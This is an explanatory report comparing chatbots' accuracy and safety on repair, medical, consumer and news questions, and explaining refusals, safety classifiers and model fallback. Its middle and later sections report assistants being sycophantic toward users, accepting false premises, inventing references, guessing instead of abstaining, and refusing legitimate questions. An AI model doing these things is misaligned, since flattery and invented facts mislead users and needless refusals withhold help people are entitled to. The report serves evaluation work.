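# How accurate and safe chatbots' technical guidance is, and how their refusals differ

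## What can happen when someone asks a chatbot for technical help

A chatbot is a computer program that replies in ordinary language to what a person types. The best-known general-purpose ones are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Its maker then trains it further to follow instructions and decline certain requests. An assistant is the whole product a person uses, which includes the model and its instructions, filters and tools.

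Technical guidance is advice that someone means to act on, in a field where mistakes have consequences. People ask chatbots how to replace a phone screen, which cleaning products not to mix, what a lab result means, how to lock a stranger out of an email account, why a program crashes, how long to incubate a culture, or what to do about a builder who has kept a deposit. Most of them cannot easily check the reply, since people who could would have less need to ask.

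Many people ask chatbots for help. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 1 billion users and that practical guidance, which includes tutoring and how-to advice, is among its leading uses. In the United States, 49% of adults have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, according to Guskin and Schreier's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026). Chatbot use is better documented for health than for most fields. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which 34% of US adults used chatbots for at least one health reason, 25% to work out what was causing symptoms and 20% to understand lab results. In Britain, the consumer organisation Which? surveyed 4,189 adults in September 2025. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* reports that about one in five always or often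 relied on AI for medical matters, one in six for finance and just over one in ten for legal issues.

### The path of a request

Suppose the back of someone's phone is bulging, and the owner asks an assistant how to take the battery out. The bulge usually means that the lithium-ion battery's materials have broken down and produced gas. A swollen battery can catch fire if someone pierces, bends or keeps charging it. Sound advice is to stop charging the phone, switch it off, avoid pressing on it and take it to a repair shop. Whether the owner gets that advice depends on more than the model. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) divide the route from message to reply into nine layers in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, and the user sees very few of them.

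A chatbot app sends the model more than the user's question. It adds a system prompt, which is a block of standing instructions from the company, and it can also add the earlier conversation, saved memories and preferences. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's apps put a system prompt at the start of every conversation to supply current information and encourage habits such as discussing topics factually. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version, which covers some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions for chats with search turned on, so outsiders cannot read the full instructions behind an answer about batteries that draws on the web.

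Instructions can conflict, so companies rank them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" in which OpenAI's hard rules come first, then the instructions of developers (firms that build their own products on the model), then the user's. A phone maker might instruct its support bot to discuss only authorised repairs. The bot would then respond to the battery question with a refusal (a reply that declines the task for reasons of safety or policy), even if the model could answer it.

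Some products also run a safety classifier, a separate automated filter that can block a request or a reply. Anthropic describes its own as smaller AI systems that detect when someone asks for a safeguarded task or when the model produces harmful output. They run on every request to the company's Fable models, including the current Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. They target offensive cybersecurity, a large part of dual-use biology (work that can serve good or harmful ends) and some kinds of AI development, and Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers broad. A question about a bulging phone is far from these topics, but a follow-up about whether the leaking fumes are poisonous is closer, since toxicology is on Anthropic's list. The classifiers also check memory, files and search results, so text that the user never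 typed can trigger a block.

If the question gets through, the model writes a reply, and its training shapes most of what that reply contains. The Model Spec, OpenAI's written standard for how its models should behave, calls for expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the damage from errors. It also sets out categories that require refusal or a "safe completion", OpenAI's (2025) term for a reply that helps only within safe limits. OpenAI concedes that training can lag behind the standard, can teach behaviour that contradicts it, and cannot cover every situation. An assistant also "rarely knows the user's full situation". It cannot tell whether the phone is hot or still plugged in, or whether the person asking repairs phones for a living.

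The model may search the web and find the manufacturer's battery instructions, or it may find an old forum thread, a kind of source that Laughlin saw assistants rely on repeatedly. A classifier can still intervene after the reply has started. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, warns that a refusal can arrive partway through an answer and advises them to discard the partial answer. That is sensible advice for the battery, because removal steps that cut off before the fire warning are worse than no steps at all.

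A refusal can therefore come from a developer's instructions, a classifier that reads the request, the model itself, or a classifier that stops a reply already under way. The person who gets it may not be able to tell which. According to Anthropic, even software that calls Claude receives the same marker, "refusal", whether a classifier blocked the exchange or the model declined. A separate field identifies the classifier responsible.

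### What the phone's owner might read

| Outcome | Reply to the battery question |
|---|---|
| Correct answer with the needed warning | How the battery comes out of this phone, why a swollen one can ignite, and why a repair shop should do the job |
| Correct answer without the warning | Accurate removal steps for this phone, and nothing about fire |
| Wrong answer | The swelling is harmless and will go down once the phone cools, so carry on charging |
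| Partial answer | Stop charging and go to a shop, with the removal steps left out |
| Abstention | The description does not show whether the battery is the cause, so someone needs to look at the phone |
| Refusal | No help with damaged batteries |
| Answer from a substituted model | Any of the above, from a different model |

The table is not a ranking. A partial answer may be what a careful technician would give an anxious owner holding a kitchen knife, but it would frustrate a professional who has the right tools and wants the steps. Abstention and refusal can look alike, but a photograph or a model number might turn an abstention into an answer, while neither will do much to change a refusal based on a rule. Refusals also vary in degree. Accurate steps without a warning are awkward to grade, because a fact-checker would find no errors in them.

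Substitution, which Anthropic calls fallback, is fairly new and easy to miss. When a classifier blocks a request to a Fable model, the app usually runs the same request on a less capable Opus model. The user sees a notice, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Users can turn fallback off, in which case a block pauses the conversation. Some requests have no fallback, and the Opus model has its own safeguards, which may also block the request. The label identifies the model but doesn't indicate the quality of its answer. For a question as ordinary as one about a swollen battery, the less capable model may well do just as good a job.

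### Why one measure is not enough

An assistant could do very well on a test that counted only wrong answers by refusing every question, or on a test that counted only refusals of legitimate questions by answering everything. The figures below are invented and describe 100 owners of swollen phones, all with good reason to ask.

| Imaginary assistant | Refusals | Wrong answers | Correct, no warning | Correct, with warning |
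|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers everything | 0 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Refuses some | 40 | 3 | 0 | 57 |

The assistant that refuses everything ranks first when we count errors and last when we count refusals. The assistant that answers everything ranks first on accuracy, with 90 correct replies out of 100. The assistant that refuses some questions leaves the most owners with advice they can safely follow, but it gives 40 owners no advice at all. Other numbers would give a different result, so it is important to report every column.

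When testers measured Claude Fable 5, which Fable 5.1 and 5.2 have since followed, some of the answers came from Claude Opus 4.8 instead. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw this on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index and counted the substituted answers, so its score blends two models. Another firm, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included the substitutes and another that treated every refusal as a failure. Both methods are defensible, because the blended score is closer to what a user with automatic switching receives, while the strict one measures how well Fable 5 does by itself.

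The broader Which? investigation put 40 everyday questions to six AI tools through a clean browser, and its experts marked the replies for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Missing answers complicate these results too, because Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, appeared for only 28 of the 40 questions. The 12 blanks apparently went unmarked, since the total of 228 reviewed replies equals 40 from each of the other five tools plus 28 from AI Overviews.

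User satisfaction also can't replace a proper test. In the survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 95% of people who use chatbots for health found the information at least somewhat helpful. An owner who followed steps that lacked a fire warning, and removed the battery without getting hurt, would presumably be just as pleased.

### Testing an app and testing an API

Most published tests use an API (application programming interface), which lets software send requests to a model, instead of the app. Researchers favour APIs because a short script can submit thousands of questions. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite a review of 113 studies on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its user or agree too readily. Of those studies, 96% relied mainly on APIs.

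*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), by Peter Kirgis and colleagues, points out that people use chatbots through apps rather than the API, which is a problem for studies that test through the API. The API lacks the app's system prompt, and it has no memory or web search unless a developer sets them up. The two also handle blocked requests differently. Claude's apps switch models automatically after a block, whereas the API returns a refusal unless the developer has configured a substitute. A researcher using the API can therefore record a refusal for a request that would get an answer in the app.

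Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters in practice. They sent identical prompts through the API and the apps to GPT 5.3 and 5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash in two modes. All of these models now have successors. The prompts came from nine standard tests, and each ran five times, in a fresh session. API replies scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average and were 2.1 points more consistent from one run to the next. The largest gap by far, nearly 12 points, was on a test of sycophancy; the gaps on the other eight tests averaged about 2.4 points. On a test of factual knowledge across many fields, probably the closest of the nine to technical guidance, the API scored 49.9% and the apps 46.0%.

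Hidden instructions do not seem to explain the difference by themselves. When the team added publicly circulated copies of the system prompts to its API requests, the accuracy gap hardly changed, though those copies may have been incomplete or out of date. The team also could not confirm that both routes reached the same version of each model. It used paid accounts with web search switched off or discouraged, so its conditions differed from those of someone asking about a battery on a free account with default settings.

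The evidence on refusals is weaker. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, both now well out of date, in October 2025 with 100 sensitive statements on subjects such as religion, politics and crime. GPT-4o, used as a judge, classed 18% of each product's web chat replies as moderated, against 9% of API replies for Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT. A second automated judge also found more moderation on the web, but put the rates at 82% and 58%. GPT-4o's verdicts on moderation matched those of the human annotators less than half the time. The apps were probably more restrictive than the APIs that month, but the size of the difference is unknown.

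The difference between apps and APIs can also go in either direction. Klem and Peters gave four assistants accounts of personal disputes and found the apps generally more sycophantic than the APIs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was an exception on one measure, siding with both parties to the same dispute in 43% of cases in the app and 82.3% through the API. The study didn't test questions about batteries, but an assistant that softens criticism might also soften a warning to an owner who mentions charging the phone all night.

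Web search can also differ between a chatbot's app and its API. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, 69.9% of Gemini's API replies combined three or more types of source, compared with 19.0% of replies in its app. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* warns, a model can change after it is tested even if its name stays the same.

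## Whether the answers are correct

An answer is correct if its statements are true, and complete if it contains everything the person needs to act on it. For example, battery removal steps without a fire warning can be correct but incomplete.

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, graded three chatbots on questions about breathing problems, using a scale they built that mostly separates incomplete answers from wrong ones. An answer scored 4 if it was accurate and complete, 3 if it had only minor gaps that would not change what the patient should do, 2 if it lacked something important or might mislead, and 1 if it contained a major factual error. A score of 0 meant a fundamentally wrong answer or no meaningful answer. The physicians grading the answers scored safety separately, because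 an accurate account of a disease can come with bad advice about how soon to see a doctor.

Of 150 answers from each chatbot, 18 from ChatGPT-5.5, 28 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 39 from Grok 4.1 were clinically unacceptable. Only 23 of those 85 answers contained a major factual error. The other 62 were unacceptable because of problems such as a missing warning sign or advice that understated how urgently the patient needed care.

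Sometimes a missing fact makes the rest of the answer false. The British telecoms regulator, Ofcom, has a voluntary code that lets customers leave a broadband contract without penalty if the speed falls short of what the provider promised. Laughlin reports that ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Meta AI all left out the fact that some providers have not signed up to it. AI Overviews and Meta AI wrongly told people they could leave any contract free of charge.

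Correct information can also come too late in the answer to help. Pu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Five Large Language Models for Parental Education in Pediatric Anesthesia*, asked chatbots whether a mother should stop breastfeeding before her child's anaesthetic. Perplexity, an AI search tool, opened with a prominent "no" and gave the correct fasting times further down. A child who has fed too recently can inhale stomach contents under anaesthesia, so a parent who read only the first line could put the child in danger.

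### Consumer questions

Which? asked its 40 everyday questions in September 2025 and published the scores that November in *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*: Perplexity 71%, Google's AI Overviews 70%, Gemini 69%, Copilot 68%, ChatGPT 64% and Meta AI 55%. The experts marked five qualities, only one of which was accuracy, so the scores are not percentages of correct answers. Another quality, ethical responsibility, depended on whether the answer carried clear warnings. A tool could therefore lose marks for a correct answer that didn't suggest seeing a professional.

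One question deliberately misstated the annual allowance for an ISA, a British tax-free savings account, by asking how to invest £25,000 when the real limit is £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax authority's rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it, and Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the spare £5,000. One of the three that corrected the error had the lowest overall score of any tool, nine points below ChatGPT.

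ChatGPT also told the testers that travel insurance is mandatory for visits to the Schengen area, the group of European countries without routine checks at their shared borders. The requirement applies only to people who travel on a visa, which UK residents do not need. Insurance may still be a good idea, but an answer to someone who asks whether they need it should distinguish legal requirements from advice.

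Laughlin found that all the tools wrongly suggested that passengers could claim compensation for a delayed or cancelled flight only if the airline was at fault, so asking a second assistant would not have exposed the error. The airline has to prove that extraordinary circumstances caused the disruption, and it may still owe money if it could reasonably have done more to get the passenger there on time. Assistants that draw on similar sources can make the same mistake, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it seems.

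Only seven points separate the top five tools, a small gap for a test of 40 questions. Google's two products, AI Overviews and Gemini, finished a point apart overall, but AI Overviews did better on legal and health questions and Gemini did better on money, consumer rights and travel. The products have also changed. OpenAI told Which? that its latest default model was GPT-5, and by the following summer medical researchers were testing ChatGPT-5.5.

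### Medical questions

One of the worst results comes from an audit in *BMJ Open*. BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) describes how researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each in February 2025. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The researchers called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm without professional guidance. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that 49.6% of answers were problematic, 30% somewhat and 19.6% highly. The only refusals among the 250 responses were two from Meta AI, to questions about anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments.

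The researchers chose subjects in which misinformation is common and wrote their questions to push the chatbots towards it, so the result does not mean that half of all medical answers are bad. They acknowledge that these choices may have inflated the share of bad answers. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition, which suggests that they cope better where the scientific consensus is well documented.

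An older study by Draelos and colleagues used questions in which patients sought medical advice. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that the share of problematic answers in that study ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Meta's Llama, and the share of unsafe answers from 5% for Claude to 13% for both GPT-4o and Llama. The models tested are also long out of date.

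Xiao and colleagues tested much newer chatbots, through their ordinary web versions, in July 2026. Their 150 questions were split equally among emergencies, problems that needed a doctor within three days, and problems that could wait or needed no doctor. Two respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them, and a third settled the important disagreements. They judged 88.0% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers acceptable, 81.3% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 74.0% of Grok 4.1's. All three models already have successors.

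The chatbots did worse on emergencies, where accuracy matters most. The acceptable shares were 96%, 92% and 88% on low-risk questions, but 78%, 68% and 58% on emergencies. ChatGPT understated the urgency of 8% of the emergencies, Gemini 16% and Grok 22%. The study deliberately included far more emergencies than a chatbot would normally see, so its overall averages are probably worse than a typical user's experience, but this doesn't affect the results for emergencies themselves.

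The researchers asked every question a second time, in a new chat, several days later. ChatGPT's advice stayed the same in substance for 94.0% of questions, Gemini's for 89.3% and Grok's for 84.7%. Outright contradictions were rare, with one for ChatGPT, three for Gemini and five for Grok. The researchers counted answers as consistent even when both gave the same bad advice. The retest is still useful because a patient sees only one answer, and most studies of this kind don't test whether the next patient would get a different one.

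Results for the same products differ in other specialities. For *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication*, Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan (2026) wrote 40 fictional cases in Turkish in which a patient asks whether to get clear aligners or fixed braces. In May 2026 they submitted the cases to ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Thinking), Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Copilot. ChatGPT's advice matched the majority view of three orthodontists in 82.5% of cases, Claude's in 67.5%, Copilot's in 42.5% and Gemini's in 37.5%. Gemini also ranked last on safety.

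In their anaesthesia study, Pu and colleagues put 33 questions from parents to five assistants in December 2025. Graders found all 33 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers accurate, compared with 32 for Copilot and 30 each for ChatGPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Perplexity. Gemini was also the only assistant with no hallucinations, which in this study included invented references, unsupported numbers and advice far outside current guidelines. It tied with Copilot on safety.

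For *Safety, accuracy, empathic communication, information quality, and readability*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked five assistants 58 questions in June 2026 about a chronic bladder pain condition. ChatGPT scored highest on accuracy, but the safety results were too close to tell the assistants apart.

| Share of answers that graders marked unsafe | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot | Other assistants |
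|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues, December 2025, 33 questions | 3.0% | 0% | 0% | DeepSeek 3.0%, Perplexity 3.0% |
| Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan, May 2026, 40 cases | 15.0% | 62.5% | 42.5% | Claude 20.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues, June 2026, 58 questions | 5.2% | 6.9% | 6.9% | DeepSeek 8.6%, Doubao 8.6% |
| Xiao and colleagues, July 2026, 150 questions | 3.3% | 6.0% | Not tested | Grok 10.0% |

Readers can compare the table's figures within a row but not between rows, because each team defined "unsafe" differently. Xiao and colleagues counted errors that could raise the risk of serious harm. Zhu and colleagues also counted answers that might cause avoidable anxiety, and Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan counted misleading advice about which treatment to choose.

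### Why the rankings reverse

Gemini ranked first in Pu and colleagues' study, which tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, and last in Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan's, which tested the later 3.5 Flash. The change of version could fully explain the drop only if the newer model were much worse, which is possible but seems unlikely.

The kind of question probably matters more. Many of the parents' questions about anaesthesia had a factual answer, whereas in the orthodontic cases the assistant had to help choose a treatment from a few sentences. Gemini recommended clear aligners in 29 of the 40 cases, while the experts favoured them in seven. All four assistants always agreed with the experts on the five mild cases. An assistant could know the facts but recommend treatments too readily, and it would then do well in the anaesthesia study and badly in the orthodontic one. The studies also differed in language, and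 the orthodontic team left web search off while Pu and colleagues let each assistant decide whether to use it.

Small samples are another problem. With 33 questions, each answer is worth three percentage points, and Pu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the five assistants. An assistant that gave unsafe answers 3% of the time would still have about a 37% chance (0.97^33) of giving none in 33 questions. Gemini's perfect score therefore can't rule out a problem that would show up in a longer test.

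The accuracy results also depend on how disagreements among the graders are settled. The three orthodontists agreed unanimously on only 17 of the 40 cases, and one of them dissented in the other 23. When the researchers rescored those 23 cases as if the dissenter had been right, ChatGPT's agreement with the experts fell from 82.5% to 57.5%, Claude and Copilot tied at 52.5%, and Gemini had 42.5%. The differences between the chatbots were no longer statistically significant. Gemini's poor safety result is less affected by this problem, because two other orthodontists graded safety, at first without seeing the experts' choices. But they disagreed about Gemini's answers more often than about any other chatbot's.

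A ranking also depends on what the graders measure. *The readability and quality paradox* cites a study of children's health advice in which Grok ranked first for reliability, Gemini for quality and DeepSeek for readability. In the bladder pain study, DeepSeek received the highest marks for empathy but tied for the most unsafe answers. That study used a paid version of ChatGPT and free versions of the other four chatbots, which may have given ChatGPT an advantage.

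Misleading questions can change the ranking again, because an assistant that knows the rules may still accept a false premise, as ChatGPT did with the ISA. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit in which six chatbots answered news questions less reliably when the prompts were imperfect. Real questions are often imperfect. For example, someone who asks how to invest a £25,000 ISA allowance has usually misremembered the limit.

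ChatGPT 5.5 had the highest accuracy or agreement with experts in all three tests from May to July 2026, each with different graders and subjects. That is still reasonable evidence that it was a good choice for medical questions that summer. The tests provide much less evidence about Claude, which only one of them included, or about models released since.

### Programming and security

People who ask a chatbot for code can often test the answer by running it, but they can still miss mistakes. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues gave ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and found incorrect information in 52% of the replies. When 12 programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones, they preferred ChatGPT's 35% of the time and overlooked its mistakes 39% of the time.

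That version of ChatGPT is several generations old, and its successors are far better at programming, so the 52% figure is out of date. The finding about overlooked mistakes may still hold, because it concerns the people reading the answers, and well-written wrong answers are no easier to spot than they were.

Security flaws are especially easy to overlook because insecure code usually runs normally. For its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, the security company Veracode gave 80 coding tasks to more than 100 models and found a security flaw in 45% of the results. Newer models were better at writing working code but not at writing secure code. Veracode has an interest in the subject because it sells tools for finding such flaws, and stronger models have since replaced the ones it tested. It also tested code rather than advice, so the results are weak evidence of whether an assistant would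 give good instructions to someone trying to get a stranger out of their email account.

### Credit for "I don't know"

When an assistant doesn't know the answer, abstaining is often the best response, but many tests give no credit for it.

Suppose two assistants take a 100-question test, and each knows 60 of the answers. On each of the other 40 questions, a guess has a one-in-four chance of being right. One assistant says it doesn't know, and the other guesses every time.

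| Imaginary assistant | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score with one point off per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits it | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Always guesses | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 40 |

If the test counts only right answers, the guesser scores ten points higher, even though it has no extra knowledge and has misled 30 people. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer puts the guesser behind.

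Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *k* points. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With no penalty, any guess with a chance of being right is worth making. With a penalty of 1, guessing is worthwhile only if the assistant is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3, only if it is more than 75% sure. A sensible penalty depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so it should be low for a film recommendation and high for the dose of a medicine.

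Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual way of scoring tests teaches models to answer even when they are unsure. OpenAI illustrated the point with two of its models, both now old, on a set of short factual questions. The model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Counting only right answers would rank o4-mini slightly higher, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong ones.

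Medical tests can have the same flaw. On the scale that Xiao and colleagues used, an outright refusal would normally score 0 for accuracy, lower than an answer with a major factual error. This made no difference in their study, because none of the 900 replies was an outright refusal and only three were partial refusals.

The orthodontic study handled this better because its experts could choose "no decision can be made without clinical examination". They chose it in 17 of the 40 cases, more often than any other option. In two further cases they wanted a specialist or surgical assessment. ChatGPT failed to call for any examination or assessment in 2 of those 19 cases, Claude in 6, Gemini in 16 and Copilot in 17. Gemini and Copilot were also less accurate and had the most safety concerns, most of which came from this failure.

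Some chatbots also invent references. In the rosacea study, ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 always gave specific references, but between 18.2% and 50.0% of ChatGPT's were invented, as were between 10.0% and 58.3% of DeepSeek's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. That will annoy readers who want sources, but it is better than sending them to look for articles that don't exist.

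### What happened when assistants declined less

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests whether leading chatbots repeat false claims about the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated 18% of the claims in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of questions they didn't answer fell from 31% to zero. The unanswered questions had included both abstentions, where chatbots said their information was out of date, and refusals, where they avoided sensitive subjects.

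The remaining replies debunked the claim, so their share follows by subtraction.

| Reply to a question about a false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the claim | 18% | 35% |
| Did not answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

False and correct answers both became more common because the chatbots were answering questions that they used to decline. Whether this counts as progress depends on how we treat non-responses. NewsGuard's headline figure, which counts only false claims, nearly doubled, but its "fail rate", which also counts non-responses as failures, fell from 49% to 35%. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the false share rose from about 26% to 35%, which is a real deterioration but a smaller one than the headline figure suggests.

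The cause is also hard to determine. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), companies changed their chatbots during that year to decline less often and gave them access to the web. Either change could have produced more false answers, and the test cannot separate their effects.

The figures also vary from month to month. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) puts the fail rate at 40% in June 2025 and 25% in July, before the 35% in August. This variation is not surprising, because each edition tests few claims. The August test used ten, according to Euronews (2025), and presented each as a neutral question, a leading question, and a request from someone trying to get around the safeguards. Only the neutral question resembles what someone who simply wants to know what happened would ask. In January 2026, with a new set of ten claims, the chatbots repeated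 more than 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

A much larger study of news answers found improvement. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) with the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. Gemini did worst, at 76%, mostly because of its sourcing, and the report found missing or misleading attributions in 72% of its answers. Across all four assistants, 20% of answers had major accuracy problems, which is the closest figure to a rate of wrong answers. An earlier BBC study had found significant problems in 51% of answers, and ASIS International gives the comparable figure in the new study as 37%. NewsGuard, by contrast, found that chatbots repeated more false claims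 over the year.

The most recent comparison is also fairly encouraging. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard that July to ask six chatbots about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. They asked about each story once neutrally and once as if it were true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Under NPR's strict standard, an answer had to challenge the story in both its opening and its conclusion. Meta AI failed on one question by presenting a fake magazine report as real and raising doubts only in the sixth paragraph.

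NPR also tested search engines to see what people would have found without a chatbot. It counted a search engine as failing if the only relevant results on its first page repeated the false story. Search engines failed more often than chatbots, and the AI summaries above the search results did worse than either. The chatbots' result can't be used to extend NewsGuard's trend line, because NPR asked different questions and none tried to get around safeguards. Google fairly objected that questions like NPR's are rare in normal use.

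Web access does not guarantee that an assistant will use a published correction. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake content and false claims that were circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published its own articles on them. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that, in his own work, AI tools make more mistakes when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In technical guidance, the same could happen with an unusual fault in an old device, where the only material online may be a few forum posts by people who were guessing.

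## Whether the advice is safe to follow

A correct answer can still hurt the person who follows it. The assistant may leave out a warning, or recommend something that is sensible for most people but dangerous for the person asking. A good answer also doesn't help if the person describes the problem badly or misreads the reply.

### Missing warnings

*Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026), by Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, tested six models on 991 repair questions from Reddit. Of these, 350 were about recovering lost data, 335 about phones and 306 about computers. A technician with more than ten years' experience in each field wrote reference answers, and a second technician checked them and revised about 3%. The team also translated every question by hand into Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh, and tested the models on both versions.

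Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored each reply from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness and practicality, and gave it a pass or fail for safety. A reply passed if it was unlikely to lead a non-expert to damage the device, risk an electrical accident or do anything else harmful.

The table shows how many replies passed. It combines the study's scores for each type of fault, weighted by the number of questions.

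| Replies judged safe | Data recovery, English | Computer repair, English | Phone repair, English | Phone repair, Bangla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 88% | 75% | 47% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 85% | 79% | 57% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76% | 76% | 47% | 51% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 67% | 40% | 22% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 66% | 36% | 13% | 13% |
| Claude 4.6 | 51% | 47% | 18% | 14% |

Phones were the most dangerous subject for every model in English, probably because they have glued-in lithium batteries and fragile connectors. On the 31 phone questions about batteries, the judge passed 24 of GPT-5.4's answers, 8 of Claude's and 2 of Gemini's.

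The researchers found that Claude's failed answers gave too little warning about battery hazards, liquid damage, power faults and invasive repairs. GPT-5.4 made similar mistakes less often. It sometimes described hazardous battery work without making clear where an amateur should stop. In data recovery, it sometimes recommended a disk repair program before telling the owner to copy the drive. A technician might recommend the same steps in the opposite order, because a repair program can change what is on the drive, and without a copy the owner can't undo any damage.

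Correctness was a very poor guide to safety. Across all 11,892 replies, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.10, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Llama 4 generally had the lowest correctness scores in phone repair, yet it passed the safety test more than twice as often as Claude. Its answers were also the least complete, and a vague answer gives the reader fewer instructions to get wrong. Practicality correlated much more strongly with safety, at 0.63, perhaps because both scores depended on what a non-expert could manage.

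#### How far to trust the safety scores

The 13% pass rate probably doesn't describe what Gemini's ordinary users receive, though it would be alarming if it did. The team's published instructions for computer repair asked for one concise paragraph with no bullets or headings, told the model to be "direct, technical, and practical", and didn't mention safety. The team adapted the same instructions for phones and data recovery. A model limited to one paragraph for the diagnosis, the fix and the tools may well drop the warnings first, whereas someone using an app would normally get a longer reply.

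The length limit can't explain everything, since it applied to all six models. Claude's phone answers were more complete than DeepSeek's, but the judge passed DeepSeek's about three times as often. It seems that Claude filled its paragraph with repair steps, while DeepSeek gave more space to caution, or at least to less risky steps. This difference appeared under a length limit, and it may shrink or disappear when the models have more room.

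The bigger problem is the judge, GPT-5.4 mini. It comes from the same family as the model that came first, and a language model may favour answers that resemble its own. It was given the technician's answer when grading correctness but not when grading safety, so it had to rely on its own assessment of what is dangerous. The pass mark was also strict. Opening a modern phone always carries some risk for a beginner, so a judge could reasonably fail any answer that explains how to do it. The study doesn't report safety scores for the technicians' own answers, which would have shown whether a good answer could pass. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that human experts would add a further check on the grading.

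The ranking within the table is therefore more informative than the percentages, and GPT-5.4's first place is less certain than it looks. But the gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini is so wide that only a very biased judge could have produced all of it. The researchers also found dangerous omissions by reading the replies, and those examples don't depend on the judge's standards in the same way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since.

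#### The same question in Bangla

GPT-5.4's pass rate on phone repair fell from 75% in English to 47% in Bangla. The difference was small for most of the other models, and Llama 4 did slightly better in Bangla. Averaged over the six models, safety fell by only about four percentage points in both computer repair and data recovery. Correctness fell more consistently, by nearly 0.4 points on the five-point scale in each field, as the Bangla answers were less technically precise and left out diagnostic details.

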